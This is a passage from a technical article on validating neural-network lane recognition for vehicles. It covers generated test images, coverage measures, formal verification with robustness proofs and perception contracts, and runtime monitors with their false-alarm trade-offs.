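Neither description alone would be enough to identify this hazard. In the semantic grid, the scene might be a dry road on a bright day with fresh paint, where nobody expects trouble, and the frame has the right format, brightness and sharpness in the syntactic description. Testers search for the pattern by working with arrays and the network's response to them. They need to know that the lane has not moved to recognise the result as an error, and they can judge the danger only if they know whether the pattern would still work on real asphalt as the car approaches.

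The evidence about what people see is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how natural the images looked on a five-point scale, and the simulated images averaged 3.89, compared with 3.98 for real ones. The raters did not mark the lane lines, so their ratings show that the simulated images look natural, but not that drivers would steer correctly.

### Generated tests that change the right answer

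Programs can search for failures by changing an image until the network's output changes. The new output is a failure only if the altered image still shows something the network should handle and the original output is still correct for it.

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examines both conditions for five such generators. It calls an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. The networks under test recognised handwritten digits, house numbers or objects in photographs. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit task, and four of the five also produced 20 for the photograph task. The networks got all of these images "wrong". Two of the 220 participants assessed each image. Two programs also judged validity by measuring how well a neural network trained on the original images could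 reconstruct each new one.

The table gives four of the results, with verdicts from SelfOracle, the more accurate of the two programs. The last column counts only images that people judged valid.

| Task and generator | Valid according to the program | Valid according to people | Original label still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, DeepXplore (changes pixels) | 35% | 81% | 92% |
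| House numbers, Sinvad (uses a generative model) | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| House numbers, DeepJanus (redraws the outlines) | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Photographs, Sinvad | 100% | 60% | 83% |

Sinvad's house numbers looked real, but people read a different digit from the original in about nine out of ten. If a 5 has turned into a 1 and the network outputs "1", the test wrongly counts this correct output as an error. Across all generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

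The programs agreed with people in 78% of cases overall, but they recognised familiar textures more reliably than meaning. They accepted photographs that people saw as a patchwork of meaningless parts and rejected legible digits with slightly noisy backgrounds.

This study did not include road scenes, where the problem may be worse because a lane boundary can move without the picture looking unusual. If a generator fades a worn dash until the network stops reporting a line, the paint may have become invisible, in which case "cannot tell" is the correct answer. If the generator shifts the line by 15 pixels, the boundary at 20 m moves by 0.3 m, and a network that follows it correctly would fail the 0.2 m limit when measured against the original label. People who have not seen the original labels should mark the lines again before anyone counts such images as failures.

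### What coverage measures predict

Coverage measures estimate how much of an input space or network a test set exercises. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work that calls coverage analysis an open challenge because the usual ways of choosing test parameters give no systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

Neuron coverage is a well-known measure for arrays. A neuron is one of the sums a network calculates, and it counts as covered if at least one test image raises its value above a threshold. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where engineers check that their tests have executed every line of code. Riccio and Tonella cite experiments in which higher neuron coverage was not necessarily associated with finding more failures, and trying to increase it could produce less natural images.

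Sahu and Carlan's stop sign experiment illustrates the difficulty. To complete a coverage measure based on pairs of neurons, they altered images until the images triggered the missing activation patterns. The network missed 98% of the stop signs in these images, compared with 3% in the original test set. The network might have a serious weakness, or the images might no longer show recognisable signs. People would have to look at the images to find out which.

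Scene-based measures count situations instead. Sahu and Carlan found 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%, in their railway test images. This figure covers only the conditions they listed, and their weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the overlap score fell from 58% to 44%.

Scene graphs add the positions of objects. A scene graph is a diagram of the objects in a scene and the relations between them, such as "lorry, on top of, left line" or "car, in, right lane". *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) groups camera images by their scene graphs. In simulation, this separated classes of inputs that cause failures better than existing techniques did. Tests with public datasets showed both potential and shortcomings. Woodlief's 2025 dissertation, *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements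 and Complex Sensor Data*, uses scene graphs to measure how fully tests cover a safety requirement.

For lane markings, a graph could distinguish a line hidden by a lorry from a line beside a lorry, whereas the pair "dense traffic and dashed line" fits both. But a graph that contains only objects and their positions is the same for a fresh line at noon and a worn line in glare. For real recordings, a program also has to build the graph from sensor data, and it may miss the same faint line that the network under test misses.

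Two other measures have a more direct link to accidents. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) uses only the sensor readings from the region that the vehicle can physically reach, and counts the distinct versions of this region in the tests. In a study with two vehicles in two simulators, higher coverage was correlated with finding more crashes. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) places tests on a two-dimensional map and measures their diversity and coverage there. These measures correlated strongly with the number of bugs found in simulated driving. Larger test sets tend to have more coverage and more crashes simply because of their size, so such correlations are most convincing when the sets are the same size.

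| Measure | Evidence that it predicts failures | What full coverage would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Weak, since more coverage does not reliably go with more failures | Whether the images show possible roads |
| Pairs of condition labels | Finding gaps led to difficult images, such as snow | Conditions missing from the list, and failures that need three conditions |
| Scene graphs | Better separation of failure classes in simulation | Contrast, noise and anything else outside the graph |
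| Reachable region (*PhysCov*) | Correlation with crashes in simulation | Probably differences in paint or light that leave the region's shape unchanged |

Since each measure misses something, Sahu and Carlan combine several of them in a process inspired by defect-based software testing, in which testers choose tests likely to expose known types of error. The team chooses a measure and identifies the type of defect it can reveal. It calculates the measure and, if the result is too low, collects images to fill the gap. It then runs the network on the new images. A lower score is useful because it exposes a weakness. The team can repeat the process with another measure. In the stop sign experiment, the missing label was snow, and adding artificial snow raised the share of missed signs from 3% to 33%.

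For the example car, the first round of testing might use pairs of conditions, the next might use scene graphs, and a later one might use noise at the levels the camera produces at night. Sahu and Carlan warn that a critical scenario counts as covered with just a single image. If the network passes on that image, the team can rule out only failure rates above 95%, at 95% confidence.

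## Formal verification and monitoring in operation

A test on one image covers one array. Formal verification covers a whole set of arrays at once, because a program calculates what the network can do anywhere in the set. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* is one of several works that give the general form of the question. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) writes it as

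for every array x: if x satisfies condition P, then the output f(x) satisfies condition Q.

For a lane network, Q is easy to write, for instance "the left boundary is between 1.6 and 2.0 m away", but P is hard to write because it must describe a set of road images in terms of pixel values.

### What a robustness proof covers

The most common choice of P starts from a recorded frame. A local robustness proof guarantees that no array within a given distance of this frame changes the output by more than a given amount. If x₀ is the frame, the limit might be 2 levels per value and the tolerance 0.1 m:

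if every value of x differs from x₀ by at most 2, then |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ 0.1 m.

For the example camera, each of the 2,764,800 values can then take five levels, so the proof covers about 5^2,764,800 arrays, a number with 1.9 million digits. The camera's next frame is almost certainly not among them, because by then the car has moved 0.93 m and pixels at the ends of a fresh dash have changed by 60 levels.

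The guarantee also does not establish that the output is correct. If the network places the boundary 0.8 m too far to the left in x₀, the proof only shows that it makes nearly the same mistake for all the neighbouring arrays. Yang and Rinard (2019) raised this objection in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*. In a robustness proof, only the frame at the centre has a label, and nothing defines the correct answer for the others. With a limit of 3 levels, the set around a frame whose worn line is 5 levels brighter than the asphalt even includes images in which the line has vanished. A robustness proof is therefore useful evidence about sensor noise and small digital manipulations, but not about wet roads or worn paint.

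Many verification tools pass ranges of values through the network. Suppose a neuron subtracts an asphalt pixel from a paint pixel. If the paint pixel lies between 98 and 102 and the asphalt pixel between 38 and 42, the difference lies between 56 and 64. The tool passes this range to the next layer and continues to the output. Simple ranges become too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. If two neurons always carry the same value, somewhere between 98 and 102, their difference is 0, but the ranges alone give −4 to 4. When the final range is too wide to settle the question, the tool can split the set of inputs into smaller parts and check each one, which may take a very long time.

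An annual competition gives an idea of the network sizes that researchers now try to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranked thirteen. α,β-CROWN won both competitions. The table shows some of the networks in the 2026 competition.

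| Network | Weights | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 |
| Collins Aerospace benchmark | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

A network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that any tool proved something about it. Even the largest input in the competition has fewer than half as many values as a frame from the example camera. Time is also a constraint, as the 18 questions about VGGNet16 had six hours in total, or 20 minutes each on average. At that rate, robustness proofs for the 300 test images of a single road condition would take 100 hours.

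A "verified" result also may not be a proof. One competing tool, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and may report that a property holds when it finds none. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Another, NNV, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone making a safety argument has to state which kind of result it relies on.

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and another chip or software version may round differently. Ladner and colleagues therefore check every reported counterexample with one fixed software version and treat outputs that miss the required limit by up to 0.0001 as a separate category. The lane team has to verify the network as it runs in the car, with enough margin for rounding.

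### Proofs over scene parameters

A condition can instead describe a change that people understand, such as higher or lower brightness. For example, let P be the condition that x is x₀ with the same integer from −20 to 20 added to every pixel value. There are only 41 such frames, so running the network on all of them shows whether the property holds. Rotation by any angle within a range also produces a finite number of different frames, though many more.

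*Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) applied such checks to 15 vision systems, including four self-driving models. It tested twelve properties involving changes such as rotation, contrast and brightness, and found thousands of violations.

These sets are tiny compared with those in a robustness proof, but their members have a meaning. Adding 20 levels to every pixel value only approximates more light on the road, because real light passes through the camera's tone curve and a darker scene usually contains more noise.

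Unlike a change in brightness, moving the camera changes the correct boundary, so a proof about camera position has to include the correct answer for each position. Yang and Rinard constructed such a proof for a network that estimates a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from a picture of a straight road with painted lines.

They divided the offsets and angles into 960,000 small tiles. Within each tile, the true offset lies in a narrow, known range, and the camera's geometry gives the lowest and highest value each pixel can take. A solver then calculated the range of the network's outputs for all arrays within those pixel limits. The largest possible gap between the true and the calculated values became the tile's error bound.

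Yang and Rinard suggest a scale of about 5 cm per unit of length. At that scale, the proof covers offsets of up to 2 m on either side and shows that the error in the offset never exceeds 63 cm. In 99% of the space of offsets and angles, the error is below 13 cm. The largest error they found by sampling was 46 cm, which means that much of the 63 cm comes from the network and not from a loose calculation. The network would meet the example car's limit of 20 cm almost everywhere, and a map of the tiles would show where it might not.

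The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors for pictures of only 32 × 32 grey pixels. Adding a third parameter, such as wear, with 100 steps would multiply the number of tiles by 100. At the same speed, the calculation would take about two months.

It also assumes an exact model of the road and the camera, which no team has for a real country road. In Yang and Rinard's model, every surface has a fixed brightness, and there is no noise, rain or missing paint. In the notation x = R(s, n), they knew R exactly and had no incidental variation n.

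### The Audi network and right-hand bends

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried to prove that a network never suggests steering strongly to the left when the road in the image bends strongly to the right. Nobody can write this property down in pixel values. The network, which came from Audi, used a camera image to calculate the next point for the car to drive to and the car's orientation, as a backup for another system.

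The first step was to train a small classifier to recognise whether the road bends right, using labels that people assigned to images. The classifier takes as input the numbers calculated in a late layer of the Audi network, not the image itself. The condition "the road bends right" then becomes "the classifier outputs yes", which a solver can handle.

The proof covers only the layers after that point, so the calculation leaves out the pixels and most of the network. The classifier and the rest of the Audi network take the same late-layer values as input, and the solver searches for values that make the classifier output yes while the network steers far left. If none exist, no image can produce this combination, whatever the earlier layers compute.

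The solver still needs limits for the late-layer numbers. Cheng and colleagues did not calculate them by allowing every possible pixel value at the input, because verification that started this way always produced counterexamples, such as images without any texture. Experts rejected these counterexamples as too far from anything a car would see. Nearly all possible pixel arrays are this unrealistic, so a search through all of them easily finds one that misleads the network.

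Cheng and colleagues instead took the limits from training data recorded on a section of the German A9 motorway in varying weather and lanes. If a neuron's value stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 throughout the data, they limited the solver to that range. Separate ranges were often too loose. If two neurons both vary between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, their separate ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. In some cases, they therefore also recorded the smallest and largest differences between neighbouring neurons.

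Another road may produce values outside these limits, so a monitor has to check the values for every frame while the car is driving. If a value falls outside the limits, the proof does not apply to that frame. Wider limits would cause fewer alarms but make the property harder to prove.

With this method, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network could not suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it would never suggest steering straight on in such a bend, and suspected a limitation of the network itself. The failed proof does not establish whether the network would make this error on a real road. The unproved property matters more for lane keeping. If the example car goes straight on in a bend with a radius of 300 m, it uses up its 0.8 m of spare room after 22 m, or 0.8 seconds.

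Some concepts could not serve as conditions. For traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier was barely better than chance, probably because the network discards information that it does not need for its output, leaving little of it in the late layers. The same could happen with "wet road" in a lane recognition network, even though wet roads are where the team most needs a proof.

The proof also assumes that the classifier is always right. If the classifier misses a right-hand bend, the proof does not cover that image. Cheng and colleagues therefore offer a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it. The guarantee also requires that the network's output be safe for any training images in which the classifier misses a right-hand bend.

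This figure can look better than it is. Suppose 10% of frames show right-hand bends and the classifier misses 2% of those. Then γ is 0.2%, and the guarantee is 99.8%. But the proof leaves out 2% of the frames with right-hand bends, and these may all come from the same few bends.

### Generated images, objects and contracts

Another way to avoid writing P in pixels is to generate the images with a second network. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso et al., 2021) does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. A trained generator turns the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers for other visual variation, into an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image. Joining the generator to the control network produces a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

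They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the possible steering commands for each cell, and used these to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. This guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, provided that its initial heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10° of the runway's direction, it also reaches an area near the centre within 16 seconds.

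The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. One version of the generator produced only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would have left out the dashes. Katz and colleagues noticed this by visually comparing its images with the training images, and they used a better version. They also measured the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest image each version could produce, and the better version came closer. However, this distance can be small even when a faraway dash is missing. The training images came from a flight simulator rather than a real camera.

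*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes the same approach, motivated by the view that there was still no established way to mathematically model the wide range of real images a system might encounter. The 2026 competition included generators that draw a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead. These networks have five inputs but up to 68 million weights.

*Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2023) starts from a real picture and changes one object in it. A detector finds the object's pixels, a transformation defines how they may change, and a third step translates the property into a form that testing or verification tools accept. One example property is that a vehicle's colour should not affect the steering angle.

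One test of the method used a network that classifies gender from photographs of faces. Changing the skin colour altered the output for 437 of 8,417 images, and changing the hair colour altered it for 502. These results came from programs that search for counterexamples, so they do not prove that the other images are safe.

For the example car, the object could be a dash whose contrast may vary from 20 to 60 levels while the reported boundary must stay in place. If the detector marks a tar seam instead, a verifier could prove that the seam's brightness does not move the boundary and leave the real line unexamined. Toledo and colleagues warn that a detection error causes false alarms in testing but a false guarantee in verification.

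A perception contract specifies, for each true state of the car, which outputs the perception software may return, so the main proof does not have to include the images. For the example car, the contract could allow any boundary within 0.2 m of the true one. The network must satisfy the contract in all the listed conditions, which researchers call conformance, and the steering must keep the car in its lane for every output the contract allows.

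Engineers can prove the second part without images, because it involves only positions, angles and steering commands. Researchers have used contracts this way for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight. Conformance depends on the images, so researchers check it with data.

Miao and colleagues corrected a car's perception in a simulator using preimages, which reverse a contract by mapping an output to the set of possible true states. The simulated car completed all 54 scenarios safely with perfect perception but only 9 with the actual networks, so the problem lay in perception, not steering. They learned the reverse contract from about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states, recorded during three hours of simulated driving. Their theorem guarantees safety if the estimated set always contains the true state, but in new test data the set contained it 91.2% of the time.

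That is too low for a guarantee. If the other 8.8% were spread evenly over the example camera's frames, the theorem would not apply to two or three frames every second. Even so, contracts seem the most practical of these methods for a team working on lane recognition, because the missing evidence is an error in metres that the team can measure for each road condition.

| Method | What the proof covers | Assumed link between scene and array |
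|---|---|---|
| Robustness proof | Arrays close to one recorded frame | The output for that frame is right |
| Camera positions (Yang and Rinard) | All offsets and angles in a range | An exact model of the road and camera |
| Late-layer classifier (Cheng and colleagues) | Late-layer values that the classifier accepts | The classifier recognises the condition, and values stay within recorded limits |
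| Generator (Katz and colleagues) | All images the generator can draw | The generator can draw everything the camera may record |
| Changed objects (Toledo and colleagues) | Chosen changes to an object in one picture | The detector found the right pixels, and the changes are realistic |
| Perception contract | Steering for all permitted outputs | The network's error stays within the contract |

### Three monitors for three kinds of trouble

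Each assumption in the last column can fail on the road, so the car needs monitors. They can check whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD), whether the array is unlike the training data, or whether the output is wrong. In the table, "alarm" means the monitor should react, and "silent" means it has no reason to.

| Situation | ODD monitor | Unfamiliar array monitor | Output error monitor |
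|---|---|---|---|
| Country road with fresh lines, but the function is approved only for motorways | Alarm | Silent | Silent |
| Hot-air balloon low over a dry motorway with clear lines | Silent | Alarm | Silent |
| Network follows a tar seam of a kind common in the training data | Silent | Silent | Alarm |

On the country road, the network reports the boundary correctly from an image that resembles many others. But using the whole function there is dangerous because nobody has tested it under those conditions, for instance with oncoming traffic. A map or satellite position can show that the car is on such a road, but the lane image may not. For conditions such as light and rainfall, the kernel-based ODD of Christensen and colleagues could serve as a monitor if the car can measure them.

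One method for detecting unfamiliar arrays uses late-layer limits, like those for the Audi network. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the training images. A poor reconstruction suggests that a new image differs from those images. The balloon could trigger an alarm even though the lane lines are clear.

Detecting that a tar seam has been reported as a lane marking requires evidence about the output itself. Results from a second network or a laser scanner might conflict with the reported line, or the line might flicker between frames. Checking whether the lane's width and curvature are plausible also provides such evidence.

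A frozen frame can get past all three monitors, so the check for repeated frames remains necessary.

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, review the research on such monitors. They point out that much of it concentrates on unfamiliar data, although familiarity is not a reliable sign of safety. They recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong outputs. This criterion is sensible for a lane network, but the ODD monitor is still needed because an untested road can be unsafe even when the network outputs the correct boundary.

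A network that returns lane positions as distances is always off by some amount, so the team first has to set the error threshold above which the monitor counts an output as wrong, such as the 0.2 m in the safety requirement.

### False alarms at 30 frames a second

The example camera delivers 108,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of them would give the driver 108 false alarms an hour, or one every 33 seconds. A monitor that combines many checks can easily reach this rate. If it watches 1,000 neurons and each leaves its limits in one normal frame in a million, it raises a false alarm on about 0.1% of frames.

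One remedy is to react only after several alarms in a row, but how well this works depends on whether false alarms occur singly or in groups. In the table, an uninterrupted group counts as one alarm, and false alarms affect 0.1% of frames in every case.

| Alarms in a row before a reaction | Added delay | False alarms per hour if independent | If 50% are followed by another | If 90% are followed by another |
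|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 108 | 54 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.07 s | 0.0001 | 14 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.3 s | Practically none | 0.1 | 4 |

The last column is probably closest to what happens on a real road. An unusual bridge or a patch of new asphalt stays in view for many frames, and a monitor that flags one of these frames will usually flag the next.

Waiting for more alarms also lets the car drift closer to the line. In the low-sun example, the car drifts 2 cm sideways per frame, and a driver who is warned at the first wrong frame stops the drift 2 cm from the line. If the monitor waits for a second alarm, the car reaches the line, and if it waits for a third, the car crosses the line by 2 cm. Automatic correction leaves more time because it can start after up to 15 wrong frames, but the car then needs another source for the lane's true position.

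Requiring an unbroken series of alarms can also miss real errors. Suppose the monitor recognises each wrong frame with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The probability that it flags all of ten consecutive wrong frames is then 35%. A rule that reacts to three alarms within five frames would detect 99% of errors that last five frames. If false alarms were independent, this rule would react to them about once in 1,500 hours. But if false alarms occurred in groups, this rule would also react to them far more often.

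With a milder first reaction, the driver would not notice most single false alarms. After one alarm, the software could set the affected boundary to "cannot tell" and steer by the other line, warning the driver only if the alarm persists. This helps only if the other line is recognized correctly, and the team has to count the frames set to "cannot tell" towards its limit on that output.

### How well detectors perform

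Published detector scores are often measured at false alarm rates that no driver would accept. One common measure is the share of invalid inputs that a detector finds when it accepts 95% of the valid ones. In the example car, rejecting the other 5% of valid inputs would cause up to 5,400 false alarms an hour. A detector can score well on this measure and still find too few invalid inputs to be useful when it is allowed to reject only 0.1% of the valid ones.

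Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% may be too high if errors are rare. Suppose the camera records 30 frames per second, the model gets one frame in 10,000 wrong, and the detector finds 90% of these errors. In an hour, the detector correctly flags about 10 frames and wrongly flags 108, so only 8% of its alarms are justified. The team should therefore ask what share of errors the detector finds at an alarm rate the team can tolerate, separately for each road condition.

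Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot be definitively ranked from current research, because evaluation procedures differ and results conflict. They cite an earlier comparison in which several detectors performed poorly despite good results in the original papers. Methods based on a classifier's confidence scores have shown promise at detecting unfamiliar or manipulated inputs, but seem to do worse at detecting actual errors, partly because neural networks can be wrong with high confidence.

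Newer methods can also be too cautious. With a 10% exclusion limit, the kernel-based ODD would have rejected about half of the valid conditions in the two aircraft tests. A lane-keeping system that switched off this often would be of little use.

Many studies do not examine what the vehicle should do after an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues list handing over to a driver and emergency braking as common reactions. A handover can be dangerous when there is little time, and so can braking hard on a motorway. They also mention switching to a backup sensor, which the example car does not have, and storing the flagged images for later training, which helps only future versions.

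A detector's score on stored images therefore does not show whether the detector makes the car safer. One approach in the survey is to run the same simulated drives with and without the monitor and measure the dangerous situations it prevents and the driving time lost because of it. For the example car, these drives should include low sun on wet asphalt, with a simulated driver who takes one second to respond.
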